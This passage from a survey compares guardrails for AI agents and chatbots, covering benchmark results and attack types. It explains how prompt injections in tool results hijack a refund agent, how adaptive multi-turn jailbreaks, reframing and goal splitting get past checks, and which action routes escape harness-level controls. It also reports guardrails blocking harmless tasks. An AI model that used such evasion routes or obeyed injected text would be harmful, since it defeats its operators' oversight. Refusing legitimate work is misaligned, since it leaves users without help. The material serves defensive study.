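FIDES goes further than deleting words by using information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. In the version Kachuee and colleagues rebuilt for their comparison, the harness stores every tool result, retrieved document and message from another agent outside the context of the planner, the model that chooses the next step. The planner receives only a reference, something like "result 1". It can put that reference into a later tool call, and the harness fills in the real value when the call runs.

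When the next step depends on the hidden data, the planner can query a second model, which reads the data but has no tools. The system also stores the second model's answer under a new reference. The planner receives the answer itself only if it is a yes or no, or one item from a fixed list.

For a refund, the planner might query the second model on whether the shop delivered the lamp in the last 30 days. It gets "yes" and requests a payment with the price as a reference. The planner never receives the gift note, so it can't follow instructions in it. The second model does process the note, and an injection might still make it answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no". FIDES limits the attacker to corrupting one answer instead of dictating the agent's next action, but if a single answer releases the payment, that could still be enough to get the refund.

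FIDES changes how the agent's loop handles data, whereas a developer can add A-Guard or CommandSans to an existing loop. Das and colleagues say that systems like FIDES give strong guarantees but add complexity and reduce what the agent can do. The rebuilt FIDES also leaves the user's own message in the planner's context, so it doesn't defend against jailbreaks.

### Goals and fixed rules

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) describes a check in LlamaFirewall that tests whether an agent's behavior is aligned with its stated goal. Llama 4 Scout, a separate language model, ran this check for the comparison with MAS-Guard. If a refund agent is supposed to deal with a broken lamp and starts changing delivery addresses, the mismatch should be visible. A forbidden refund is harder to spot this way because paying refunds is the agent's goal.

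AgentSpec doesn't try to judge goals. Its rules have a trigger, a condition and an enforcement, and the agent's software evaluates them when an action is about to run. The shop could write one like this:

- trigger: the model requests a refund
- condition: the delivery date is more than 30 days ago
- enforcement: stop the call.

The customer can't change the date in the shop's database by arguing, so this rule closes the gap that A-Guard's third expert leaves open. But a rule is only as reliable as the facts it uses. The shop also requires that the goods are damaged, and no database field records that independently. If the agent fills in "damaged: yes" from the customer's message, a rule that reads this field only checks the customer's own claim.

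### Risks that build up over several steps

In some harmful runs, no single step looks wrong. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that locates an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to the folder. Each action is routine, but together they publish confidential data. A guardrail could have a language model check the full history at every step, but each check can take several seconds, and the checks get slower as the history grows.

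DreamGuard instead keeps a summary of the run as a fixed-size set of numbers, which a small neural network updates at each step. The network uses the summary and the proposed action to predict the summary after that action. It then computes an immediate score $p^{\text{haz}}_t$, which estimates whether the action would cause harm now, and a prefix score $p^{\text{pre}}_t$, which estimates whether the run so far is heading towards harm.

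To train the prefix score, the researchers need a target for steps that are harmless in themselves. If the first harmful action comes at step $t^{\text{haz}}$, an earlier step $t$ within a fixed distance of it gets the target

$$y^{\text{pre}}_t = \exp\!\left(-\frac{t^{\text{haz}} - t - 1}{\rho}\right).$$

The step just before the harm gets a target of 1, and earlier steps get lower targets. The constant $\rho$ sets how fast the target falls with each step back.

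A single raised prefix score means little, so DreamGuard keeps two averages of it. One is a running average that fades slowly ($p^{\text{ema}}_t$), and the other covers only the most recent steps ($p^{\text{win}}_t$). It combines both with the immediate score using a "noisy-or" rule, which in its usual form is

$$S_t = 1 - (1 - w_1 p^{\text{haz}}_t)(1 - w_2 p^{\text{ema}}_t)(1 - w_3 p^{\text{win}}_t),$$

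with weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. Suppose all the weights are 1 and the three scores are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Then $S_t = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.73$, higher than any of the three alone. The verdict follows from two thresholds:

$$d_t = \begin{cases} \text{block} & \text{if } p^{\text{haz}}_t \ge \lambda_{\text{block}}, \\ \text{hold} & \text{otherwise, if } S_t \ge \lambda_{\text{hold}}, \\ \text{pass} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

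DreamGuard can hold an action on accumulated suspicion alone but can never block it on that basis, which seems right because early evidence is usually weak. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds from the scores of safe runs to limit false alarms. They report that DreamGuard stepped in before the first harmful action in 96.3% of the unsafe long runs. The difference between *hold* and *block* may be small in practice, since the published algorithm ends the run in both cases.

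### Blocking or correcting

A guardrail that stops an attack can also keep the agent from finishing the user's task. Kachuee and colleagues traced one case in which an agent had to search a research database and summarise what it found, while an added instruction told it to call a malicious tool. Three defences count as successful in this case, but the user got no summary with any of them. A-Guard blocked the input, so the agent did nothing. ToolSafe blocked the malicious call later, but the agent didn't return to its original task. With the delimiter defence, the agent searched the database but never wrote the summary.

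Blocking harmless actions by mistake does the same damage without an attack. AgentDoG, another guardrail in the comparison, classified a harmless web search for the name of the Zodiac killer as unsafe, and the agent returned an empty answer. The problem can be severe with detectors that block on suspicion. When Das and colleagues put one around an agent running on GPT-4o, the agent's task completion rate in the absence of attacks fell from 69% to 7%.

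Corrective feedback gives the agent another try. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, present a system called TRIAD, whose guard model returns *proceed*, *update* or *refuse* along with a written explanation. Suppose a gift note has led the refund agent to request a payment for a different order. The steps are then:

1. The guard model receives the conversation, the list of tools and the agent's plan before the harness runs the call.
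2. It returns *update* and explains that the customer asked about a lamp and that the other order came up only in a tool result.
3. The harness adds this explanation to the agent's context, and the agent proposes a new action.
4. The guard model checks the new action. It can ask for up to three revisions, and if it still doesn't approve, the run ends without the call.

The *refuse* verdict is for requests that are harmful from the start. The agent then writes a refusal and calls no more tools. Long exchanges between the two models are rare. In the tests, 93% of *update* verdicts led to a final verdict after one revision, and only 2.5% reached the limit.

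Sun and colleagues trained the guard model, Tri-Guard, on recorded runs of agents on a collection of 5,288 tasks. They labelled each run by the tools the agent had called: *proceed* for a clean run, *update* for a hijacked run where the original task was legitimate, and *refuse* for a harmful request. GPT-5.4 then wrote the explanations, and the researchers discarded any whose verdict didn't match the label.

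One experiment compared different guard models in the same feedback loop to see how much this training matters. The agent ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and the attacks arrived in tool results.

| Guard model in the loop | Attacks that succeeded | Original task completed | Runs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| TS-Guard, the model from ToolSafe | 4.2% | 0.6% | 94.6% |
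| Qwen3.5-9B, before the training | 4.8% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Tri-Guard, the same model after it | 6.1% | 61.6% | 13.9% |

A chance to revise isn't enough for the agent to complete the task, since with two of the guard models it had the same chance and mostly refused. TS-Guard is at a slight disadvantage in this comparison because it wasn't trained to give three verdicts, but the two rows for Qwen3.5-9B differ only in training. Averaged over four agent models, that training raised task completion from 26.5% to 72.7%, but it also raised attack success from 5.4% to 7.8%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and point out that the injected text stays in the agent's context while it revises.

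That trade-off is probably acceptable for an agent that summarises documents, but one that pays out money may be better off refusing. TRIAD also doesn't remove false positives. The Qwen3-32B agent refused 1% of a separate set of harmless tasks without a guardrail and 17% with Tri-Guard.

Feedback has another drawback when the user is the attacker. If a refund agent passes the guard model's explanation on to a customer who is attacking it, the customer learns what to change. Kachuee and colleagues warn that attackers could use guardrail feedback to develop stronger attacks, and they have not published the exact instructions for their experts.

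### What the checks cost

A-Guard adds four model calls to the lamp refund, one each for the customer's message, the order record, the refund request and the payment tool's receipt. The agent needs three calls of its own, to request the look-up, request the refund and write the reply. So the guardrail more than doubles the number of model calls, even though the look-up request is exempt.

Sun and colleagues measured the delay TRIAD adds. An average step took 1.88 seconds without it and 6.98 seconds with it, including any revisions. At those averages, a 20-step task would take about 2 minutes and 20 seconds instead of about 38 seconds. The slowest step took 27.5 seconds, and the longest delays usually occurred when the context was long and the step went through the maximum number of revisions.

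DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per call, or half a second over 20 steps. It is this fast because it never generates text, so it also can't give the agent an explanation. A developer who wants corrective feedback therefore has to use the slower kind of guardrail, at least for the steps where a correction is likely to help. A cascade like Anthropic's would be the obvious compromise.

Slow checks also matter for security because MAS-Guard has a time limit, which Kachuee and colleagues set at 45 seconds per event in most of their tests. A guard model that reasons at length about an attacker's text may be vulnerable to attacks that make models reason for too long.

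### Actions that no check sees

All of these methods assume that the action reaches the guardrail. To test that assumption, Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a tool call over the network, a script that opens its own connection or a process that keeps running after the tool call returns. They then worked out which routes a control can check from different positions. A control built into the harness, where most in-agent guardrails sit, reliably checks five of the 15.

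Five routes escape every control that sits above the operating system's kernel, the core program through which all other software reaches files and the network:

- a tool's own code opens files or connections directly
- the agent contacts a helper program on the same machine, which acts for it
- the agent hands a job to a scheduler, which runs it later
- a process outlives the tool call that started it
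- a tool server sends a request back to the harness.

The researchers also ran 15 fixed actions on real systems and used a sensor in the kernel to record what happened. One set-up combined the harness's permission checks with a gateway, a program that inspects the traffic to tool servers. The set-up checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting processes and opening network connections, took effect unchecked in every run.

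A control inside the kernel had almost the opposite result. It checked seven of those eight actions and stopped one of the seven, but it missed the eighth action and all seven tool calls. A kernel control can detect that a program opened a file, but not which tool or conversation the request came from. If both controls had run together without interference, they would have missed one of the 15 actions.

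The measurements cover only four of the 15 routes, and the results for the other 11 come from analysing the designs. An action counts as "checked" if it went through the control, even if the control made the wrong decision. Still, the eight unchecked actions matter for anyone who puts a guardrail around a programming agent. The refund agent has two tools and few other ways to act, so checks on its tool calls cover nearly everything it can do. An agent like Codex runs commands on a computer, and a guardrail may approve a command that starts a script without checking what the script does next.

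## Benchmark tests with fixed sets of attacks

A researcher can compare guardrails by running the same attacks against each of them and counting how many succeed. Since the agent and the attacks stay the same, differences in the results come mostly from the guardrails. If the test also includes legitimate tasks, the researcher can measure how much each guardrail hinders honest users.

Kachuee and colleagues compared MAS-Guard with eight rival defences on 6,615 attacks and 1,850 legitimate tasks from six benchmarks, using three agent models: GPT-5.6-Terra from OpenAI, Muse-Glimmer-30B from Meta and Grok-4.3 from SpaceXAI. Without a guardrail, 27.1% to 30.9% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With MAS-Guard, the rate fell to 4.8% for GPT-5.6-Terra, 4.2% for Muse-Glimmer and 8.8% for Grok-4.3. No rival had a lower overall rate with any of the three models.

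Few of these attacks are classic jailbreaks. In Agent Security Bench (ASB), the attacker plants instructions in the user's message, a tool result or the agent's memory to make the agent call a malicious tool. OverThink hides irrelevant puzzles in retrieved documents to make the model waste reasoning on them. In ACIArena, a compromised agent passes harmful instructions to other agents, and TAMAS adds agents that collude or impersonate one another. AgentLeak and OmniLeak test whether private data leaks. These benchmarks are suitable for testing a system that protects several agents from injections, but they provide little evidence on whether MAS-Guard would stop a customer who argues for a forbidden refund.

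### Which layer stops which attacks

Kachuee and colleagues also switched off parts of MAS-Guard and repeated the tests with GPT-5.6-Terra. The table shows the attack success rate in percent with only the system layer (the Charters and routes), only the in-agent layer (A-Guard), and both. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Benchmark | Attacks | No guardrail | System layer | A-Guard | Both |
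|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | 1,000 | 24.0 | 11.1 | 23.8 | 11.0 |
| AgentLeak | 666 | 23.1 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 5.0 |
| ASB | 1,270 | 44.6 | 38.9 | 15.0 | 13.2 |
| OmniLeak | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OverThink | 2,324 | 34.5 | 34.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TAMAS | 355 | 7.6 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| All attacks | 6,615 | 27.1 | 22.0 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| Six benchmarks counted equally | | 22.3 | 15.4 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
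| All attacks except OverThink | 4,291 | 23.0 | 15.1 | 12.1 | 7.5 |

A-Guard is strongest where the attack enters through a message or a tool result. It stopped every OverThink attack and cut the success rate on ASB by two-thirds. It made almost no difference on ACIArena, where the harmful text travels between agents, because it doesn't check messages between agents. The system layer more than halved the success rate there. In the part of ACIArena that uses MetaGPT, a team of agents, 28.7% of the attacks succeeded with A-Guard alone, and none did once the researchers added the system layer's checks on meaning. Those checks account for nearly all of the system layer's effect. Alone, they lowered the overall rate to 21.7%, while the code-based checks alone lowered it only to 26.4%.

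The system layer had an advantage because its Charters drew on each benchmark's documentation and sample cases, though not on the cases in the test. The Charters for ACIArena, for instance, forbid agents to pass on the made-up identity and credentials that the benchmark's attackers try to extract, and ban the kinds of sabotage that it tests. A shop owner who had to guess at future attacks would probably write a weaker policy. A-Guard didn't have this advantage, since the researchers tuned its instructions on other benchmarks.

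Most of the rival defenses had no comparable policy to work from, but one of them, FIDES, still did better on some benchmarks. FIDES keeps untrusted data away from the planner, and only 1.2% of the ACIArena attacks and none of the AgentLeak attacks succeeded against it. However, 39.3% of the ASB attacks succeeded, probably in part because some of ASB's instructions arrive in the user's own message, which the rebuilt FIDES leaves in the planner's context.

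The test had no simulated user to answer when A-Guard asked for confirmation of a tool call, so the software withheld the call, just as if A-Guard had blocked it. Real users sometimes approve things without reading them, which would let through some of the attacks counted here as stopped. Users would also approve legitimate calls that the software withheld, so the test may understate both attack success and utility.

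### How much each benchmark counts

The overall rate is an average over attacks, so a benchmark with more attacks has more influence on it. If benchmark $b$ contains $n_b$ attacks and a share $r_b$ of them succeed, then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{overall}} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\, r_b}{\sum_b n_b}.$$

OverThink supplies 2,324 of the 6,615 attacks (35%). It involves a single agent that answers questions from documents. Kachuee and colleagues wrote no system-layer rules for it, so the system layer could not stop any of these attacks, but they still count toward the average.

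The system layer alone reduces the overall attack success rate by 19%. The reduction is 31% if the six benchmarks count equally and 34% if OverThink is left out. A-Guard's reduction instead drops from 71% to 59% and then 48%, and the reduction with both layers drops from 82% to 76% and then 68%. MAS-Guard works well under any of these weightings, but A-Guard's large lead over the system layer comes mostly from OverThink, which also accounts for more than half of the attacks that MAS-Guard prevented with GPT-5.6-Terra. The other five benchmarks are more relevant to an owner who has no reason to worry about agents wasting reasoning.

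Because of the weighting, the overall rates also understate the differences between the models. Without a guardrail, these rates are all close to 30%, but no OverThink attack succeeded against Grok-4.3, while about a third did against each of the others. On the remaining five benchmarks, 23% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra, 27% against Muse-Glimmer and 48% against Grok-4.3. With MAS-Guard, about one in seven of those attacks still succeeded against Grok-4.3.

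OmniLeak has the opposite problem. Its developers had not published their code or data, so Kachuee and colleagues rebuilt it, and the rebuilt attacks almost never worked on GPT-5.6-Terra or Muse-Glimmer, even without a guardrail. Attacks that already fail can't show whether a guardrail helps, and including a thousand of them pulls every average towards zero.

How effective a defence appears can depend heavily on the benchmark and the model. The delimiter defence, which puts untrusted text between tags, reduced the overall attack success rate by 67% with GPT-5.6-Terra, mainly because it stopped nearly all of the OverThink attacks. It reduced the rate by 15% with Grok-4.3, which wasn't vulnerable to those attacks even without the defence.

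LlamaFirewall's results vary just as much. With Grok-4.3 on ASB, it cut the attack success rate from 70.8% to 12.9%, a relative reduction of 82%. With GPT-5.6-Terra on OverThink, the rate was 34.5% without it and 35.4% with it. Averaged over the six benchmarks with GPT-5.6-Terra, LlamaFirewall lowered the rate from 27.1% to 22.1%. A developer's impressive figure for a guardrail and a rival's poor one can therefore both be correct if the two tested it on different models or benchmarks.

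LlamaFirewall's set-up may also have affected the comparison. Kachuee and colleagues switched off part of its code scanner because much of the text in these benchmarks isn't code, and they let events through whenever a scanner failed.

### The cost to honest users

Kachuee and colleagues also measured utility with each defence. These are the overall results for GPT-5.6-Terra:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Utility on legitimate tasks |
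|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 50.0% |
| MAS-Guard | 4.8% | 48.4% |
| FIDES | 8.2% | 43.3% |
| Delimiter | 9.0% | 45.1% |
| ToolSafe | 10.6% | 40.5% |
| AgentDoG | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 19.1% | 37.7% |
| LlamaFirewall | 22.1% | 48.5% |
| Sandwich | 26.3% | 50.1% |
| ACI-Sentinel | 27.8% | 47.2% |

The researchers set the minimum acceptable utility for this model at 47.9%. Only MAS-Guard, LlamaFirewall and the sandwich defence, which repeats the task after untrusted text, stayed above it, and the last two stopped few attacks. ACI-Sentinel, which cuts an agent's answer down to the parts relevant to the question, lost some utility without lowering attack success. MAS-Guard has the best combination of utility and protection by a wide margin, though its utility was only half a percentage point above the minimum.

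The losses vary widely across tasks. AgentDoG cut utility on OmniLeak's database and email tasks from 65.2% to 18.6%. FIDES hardly affected those tasks and did slightly better than the unguarded agent on ASB, but it lowered accuracy on OverThink's questions from 81.3% to 49.1%, probably because the planner has to answer from documents that FIDES blocks it from reading. An organization whose agent only moves structured data between tools could use FIDES and lose much less utility than FIDES's average loss.

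Guardrails could also reduce utility more with a more competent agent. The unguarded agents scored only 50% to 59% on the legitimate tasks, and on TAMAS, GPT-5.6-Terra made only 18.7% of the required tool calls. A guardrail has little effect on the score for tasks that the agent would have failed anyway.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* contains a more extreme example. The study tested six guardrails on a simulated household robot that planned its movements with GPT-4o. It used 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones, which it disguised or modified with five kinds of attack. Without a guardrail, 47.7% of the attacks ended in the intended physical harm. RoboSafe, which checks every movement just before the robot makes it, cut this to 5.8%, the lowest rate in the study. But it also blocked 91% of the safe instructions, and the share of safe tasks that the robot completed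 fell from 64.8% to 11.3%.

RoboSafe stepped in on about 93% of the unsafe instructions but barely distinguished them from the safe ones. A simple text check with Llama Guard 3 Vision stepped in on 60% of the unsafe instructions and 2.7% of the safe ones, and it reduced the rate of harm to 20.1%. RoboSafe looks better on attack success alone, but most households would soon switch it off because it also interrupts so many safe instructions.

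In that study, Llama Guard 3 Vision let through 40.0% of attacks when it received only the instruction and 54.5% when it also received the robot's camera image. EMBGuard, a guardrail designed for robots, likewise let through more attacks with the image. The researchers suggest that an ordinary kitchen or living room looks harmless, which makes the model more likely to judge the instruction safe. The image also reduced false positives, which fits that explanation.

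Some guardrails raise the number of tasks an agent completes. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 office and customer-service scenarios. Of these, 398 were ordinary tasks and 182 contained a disturbance such as an injected instruction, an error message or incomplete data. A run counted as correct only if the agent made the right tool calls and gave an accurate reply. The best combination of model and software framework got 74.8% right. The stronger models failed mostly by leaving out a required step, for example by creating an appointment without first checking the calendar for conflicts. A refund agent can make the same kind of mistake without being attacked, by paying before it has looked up the order.

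Naik and colleagues then added three rule-based checks that run before each tool call. They detect invalid arguments, skipped steps and redundant calls, and return feedback so that the agent can try again. The checks recovered 19.9% of the failed runs, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. For an agent that fails one task in four, that would mean about five more successes per hundred tasks. The checks also outperformed safety instructions in the system prompt with all six models, by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points. But the team designed them around failures seen on this benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks.

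### Jailbreaks against a single model

The tests closest to classic jailbreaks involve a chatbot without tools. Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail configurations for Llama-3-8B-Instruct against nine kinds of jailbreak. Without a guardrail, the jailbreaks had an average success rate of 23.7%. The best configuration was GuardReasoner, a model that reasons step by step before classifying a prompt, which lowered the average to 13.5%.

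That is a modest reduction of 43%, but the average again depends heavily on one attack. X-Teaming, in which several cooperating models plan and revise an attack over a whole conversation, succeeded 91% of the time without a guardrail and 92% with GuardReasoner. Over the other eight attacks, GuardReasoner lowered the average success rate from 15.2% to 3.7%, a reduction of 76%. X-Teaming makes the overall result look worse, whereas one large benchmark makes it look better in the MAS-Guard tests.

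Other guardrails are more specialised. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, stopped all 1,000 jailbreak prompts that users had shared online, but it let through 99.5% of the prompts from ActorAttack, which spreads its harmful aim over several harmless-looking messages. A filter that looks for unnaturally worded text caught some of the prompts that contained machine-generated strings of characters and let every other kind through. With SmoothLLM, which randomly swaps characters in the prompt, the average attack success rate was 30.3%, higher than without a guardrail. Almost all of the increase comes from ActorAttack, whose success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. The paper doesn't explain why.

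GuardReasoner used the most memory of all the guardrails, added one of the longest delays and had a comparatively high false positive rate. Wang and colleagues combined five measures into a single score that gives equal weight to attack success, the share of attacks let through, delay, memory and false positives. The GuardReasoner configuration with the lowest attack success came last by that score. Prompt Guard came first, although it let about 60% of the attacks through. The ranking might suit a company with very little computing power, but a company that fears serious misuse of its model should probably ignore it.

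The trade-off also depends on where the check happens. WildGuard, another guardrail model, wrongly flagged more than 10% of the harmless but toxic-looking OR-Bench prompts when it examined only the prompt, and less than 5% when it also examined the reply. The reply usually makes it clearer whether a question about poison was harmless, such as one about gardening. But the user then has to wait until the model has finished its answer and the guardrail has checked it.

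*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this comparison with both the model and its guardrails running on encrypted text that the server could process but not read. The encryption changed only 0.3% of the guardrails' decisions, so the results should also apply to the unencrypted versions. Llama Guard 3 judges the text of a prompt, while JBShield and GradSafe use signals from inside the protected model. The first two columns of figures are averages over six kinds of attack.

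| Guardrail | Attacks let through | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.0% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.7% | 7.1% | 1.83% |
| JBShield | 77.0% | 11.0% | 0.06% |
| GradSafe | 62.3% | 10.8% | 0.17% |

JBShield blocked nearly a quarter of the attacks but prevented no harm. It stopped 54 of the 100 prompts from AutoDAN, an automated attack, but the success rate stayed at 2% because all 54 would have failed anyway. Counting only blocked prompts would therefore make JBShield look useful. Its very low false positive rate is not impressive either, because a guardrail that rarely blocks anything will also rarely block harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 did prevent harm, with the largest drop for prompts containing machine-generated strings, where the success rate fell from 13% to 2%.

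The two studies also show that an absolute success rate means little on its own. Both tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with what appear to be the same 315 Bengali prompts and the same 600 ActorAttack conversations. Without a guardrail, Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 4.4% for the Bengali prompts and 22.7% for ActorAttack, while Min and colleagues measured 9.5% and 16.3%. The studies used different models to judge the replies, and Min and colleagues limited each reply to 200 tokens. Such differences matter less when comparing guardrails within one study, because the same judge assesses every guardrail.

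### Attacks that respond to the defence

A fixed attack gives the guardrail one chance to fail, while a real attacker can try something else after a block. Most of the attacks in these studies don't do that. Of the nine in Wang and colleagues' tests, three were the same for every model and guardrail. Three more were tailored to the protected model but didn't change with the guardrail, and three were adaptive. Four of the nine show how GuardReasoner fared against different types:

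| Attack | Type | Success without a guardrail | Success with GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that users shared online | Fixed, one message | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | Adaptive, one message | 49.0% | 1.0% |
| ActorAttack | Fixed, several messages | 22.7% | 14.3% |
| X-Teaming | Adaptive, several messages | 91.0% | 92.0% |

LLM-Fuzzer keeps mutating its prompts but almost always failed, so adaptation alone evidently isn't enough to defeat a good guardrail. Spreading the attack over several messages helped more, and combining the two was highly effective. The four attacks also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't fully isolate the effect of either method. Guardrails other than GuardReasoner were vulnerable too. X-Teaming succeeded at least 85% of the time against every configuration except Gradient Cuff, against which it succeeded 64% of the time. Guardrails that examined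 both the prompt and the reply did no better.

An attack can also be automated without adapting to the guardrail. In the household robot study, an attack called RoboPAIR revised each instruction over ten rounds based on the responses of the robot's planning model, without using the guardrail's verdicts. The study's low bypass rates are therefore for an attacker who has never been able to practise against the guardrail.

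An attacker who can't revise anything but can choose the most effective of the study's five attacks for each guardrail could do much better than the averages suggest. Llama Guard 3 Vision's text check let through 40% of the attacks on average, but 67% of those in which a model had reworded the instruction to sound harmless. EMBGuard's text check let through 33% on average, but 65% of RoboPAIR's instructions.

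## Experiments that change only how a request is presented

A guardrail works from the text and context it receives, but whether a request is harmful depends on what the person wants and what happens afterwards. A nurse and a poisoner can ask about a drug in the same words. Semantic reframing exploits this by making a forbidden request resemble one the guardrail should allow.

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, explain the effect with a simple model of a decision. A prompt $X$ combines a goal $G$ with a framing $F$. The goal determines the task $T$, which has benefits $r_T$ and penalties $b_T$, and the framing determines how much weight $\omega(F)$ each consideration gets. The language model complies if the weighted total exceeds a threshold $U$:

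$$\Pi(X) = \omega(F)^\top (r_T - b_T) > U.$$

Suppose a task scores 4 for usefulness and −6 for risk, and the threshold is 0. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the total is $1.2 - 4.2 = -3$, so the model refuses. If a new framing shifts the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, the total becomes $3.2 - 1.2 = 2$ and the model complies, although the task is just as risky. The idea comes from psychology, where people react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate. Farzam and colleagues didn't measure such weights inside a model, so the formula only illustrates how reframing could work. The same reasoning would apply to a guardrail that is itself a language model.

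### Kinds of reframing

Attackers often claim a professional or educational purpose, such as research, teaching or medical work. Anyone can make this claim, and many honest users do. Other attackers claim to have permission. The Indian Express reports that researchers at the security firm LayerX got Claude to attack a computer network by claiming to be testing its defences. Companies do hire people to test networks this way, so a guardrail that blocked every such request would also hinder legitimate testers.

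Fiction gives a model a legitimate reason to write about crime. Verse does so less clearly, since it changes the style and vocabulary of a request more than its purpose. Still, according to the same article, researchers in Italy used poetic language to get 31 AI systems to ignore their safety controls.

In a prompt injection, the attacker can present an order as a rule or a fact. For example, a gift note might misstate the shop's refund policy without telling the agent to do anything. CommandSans, which deletes instructions from tool results, may miss such a note because a false statement about a policy isn't an instruction. One reframed injection did get past it in testing.

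Finally, an attacker can split a goal into parts that each look harmless. The attacker then doesn't need a false explanation for any part, and a guardrail that checks each part separately may not flag any of them.

### Changing the words, the characters or the purpose

In *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, Buskila (2026) found that making prohibited requests look like legitimate tasks raised a small medical model's compliance from 29.0% to as much as 53.1%. Blunt insistence had little effect. The experiment tested the model's trained refusals, not an external guardrail, and the exact rates depend heavily on which judge scores the replies.

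Rewording an attack without changing its framing had the opposite effect in *GuardrailAgent*. The experiment started with 1,440 jailbreak prompts aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model. Another model replaced words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping once a prompt was too different from the stored attacks for the guardrail's first tool to flag it.

| | Original prompts | Reworded prompts |
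|---|---|---|
| Passed the whole input check | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Succeeded against the model | 4.9% | 1.4% |

The rewording got 232 prompts past the comparison with stored attacks. The second tool, which compares a prompt with summaries of known strategies, stopped all but 48 of these. The rewording also seems to have weakened the attacks, since only 20 of those 48 (42%) succeeded, compared with about 71% of the original prompts that passed the input check. This doesn't disadvantage attackers, who can still use the original when it works better.

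Synonym changes leave both the goal and the claimed situation as they were, so they aren't reframing. If a prompt tells the model to play a character without rules, changing every adjective leaves that instruction in place, and the second tool can still detect the strategy. Reframing would replace the role play with a different reason for the request. The test therefore shows that the guardrail doesn't depend on exact wording, but not how well it handles a new stated reason.

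GuardrailAgent's results on an attack called PAIR are more relevant, because Farzam and colleagues treat PAIR as a well-known example of reframing. In PAIR, one model repeatedly revises a request based on another model's responses. GuardrailAgent detected 70% to 77% of PAIR prompts, depending on the target model, but 100% of prompts from two fixed role-play templates. Its developers concede it may be less effective against attacks that exploit deeper ambiguities of meaning.

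Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, compared disguised characters with changed purposes in one experiment. They sort defences into four checkpoints, according to whether a check applies to the input or the output and whether it looks for literal text or intent. They then altered 81 harmful requests in ways meant to get past particular checkpoints, and sent a total of 3,312 prompts to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. A judge gave each reply a level $\ell$ from 0 for a complete refusal to 3 for full compliance. The weighted success rate over $n$ replies is

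$$\text{WASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\ell_i}{3}.$$

The ranges in the table cover the three models.

| What the change was meant to get past | Weighted success rate | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original request) | 7–21% | 2–11% |
| Checks on the literal input | 8–22% | 3–12% |
| Checks on the input's intent | 45–72% | 3–33% |
| Checks on the output | 51–87% | 24–61% |

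Disguising characters worked slightly worse than the plain request, and the models sometimes recognised the disguise. Changing the purpose of the request was much more effective by the weighted measure, but not always by the stricter one. With GPT-5, the weighted rate for these prompts was 62%, but only 7% of the replies complied fully. For both figures to be right, around nine in ten replies must have contained something the judge considered harmful.

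It is hard to tell how serious those partial successes were. The judge had to decide whether a reply contained most of the requested information, but it was given only the category of harm, not the original request. A general account of how a scam works might get a high score even though it would mainly help people avoid the scam. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the three models under test, although it agreed with a manual check on 91% of 100 replies.

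The prompts in the last row also contained a false purpose, so they combined two methods, and their high rates don't show that output checks are the weakest. Companies don't disclose how their defences work, so Dhahbi and Thimmaraju could observe only the replies. A failure they attribute to an input check may have been a failure of the model's training.

### A goal split into harmless-looking parts

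In an application with several agents, a planning model may itself split the goal into steps. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who wants the board to have live access to customer account figures. One agent extracts the records, another reformats them and a third publishes them to an outside service. Each step is routine, but together they send personal data out of the company without the approval its rules require. The employee submits one ordinary request and doesn't have to plant anything in the system.

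A language model wrote 14 such requests for work in finance, security and human resources. The planner ran on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and divided each request into three parts. Ten of the 14 plans (71%) counted as policy violations. The input filter flagged none of the requests. Ahad and colleagues state that every part passed six families of classifiers, but their detailed results are less uniform:

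| Check | What it examined | Flags on the attack plans | Flags on honest plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, KoalaAI, ToxBERT and Aegis | Single parts | 0 of 42 for each | 0 of 24 for each |
| WildGuard | Single parts | 16 of 42 | 7 of 24 |
| Prompt Guard | The whole plan | 11 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| Rules that track data | The whole plan | 12 of 14 | 0 of 8 |

Only Llama Guard and KoalaAI could block anything in this set-up. WildGuard and Prompt Guard raised flags, but they also flagged honest plans so often that the flags were of little use. WildGuard seems to have reacted to words such as "all", which are common in ordinary office requests.

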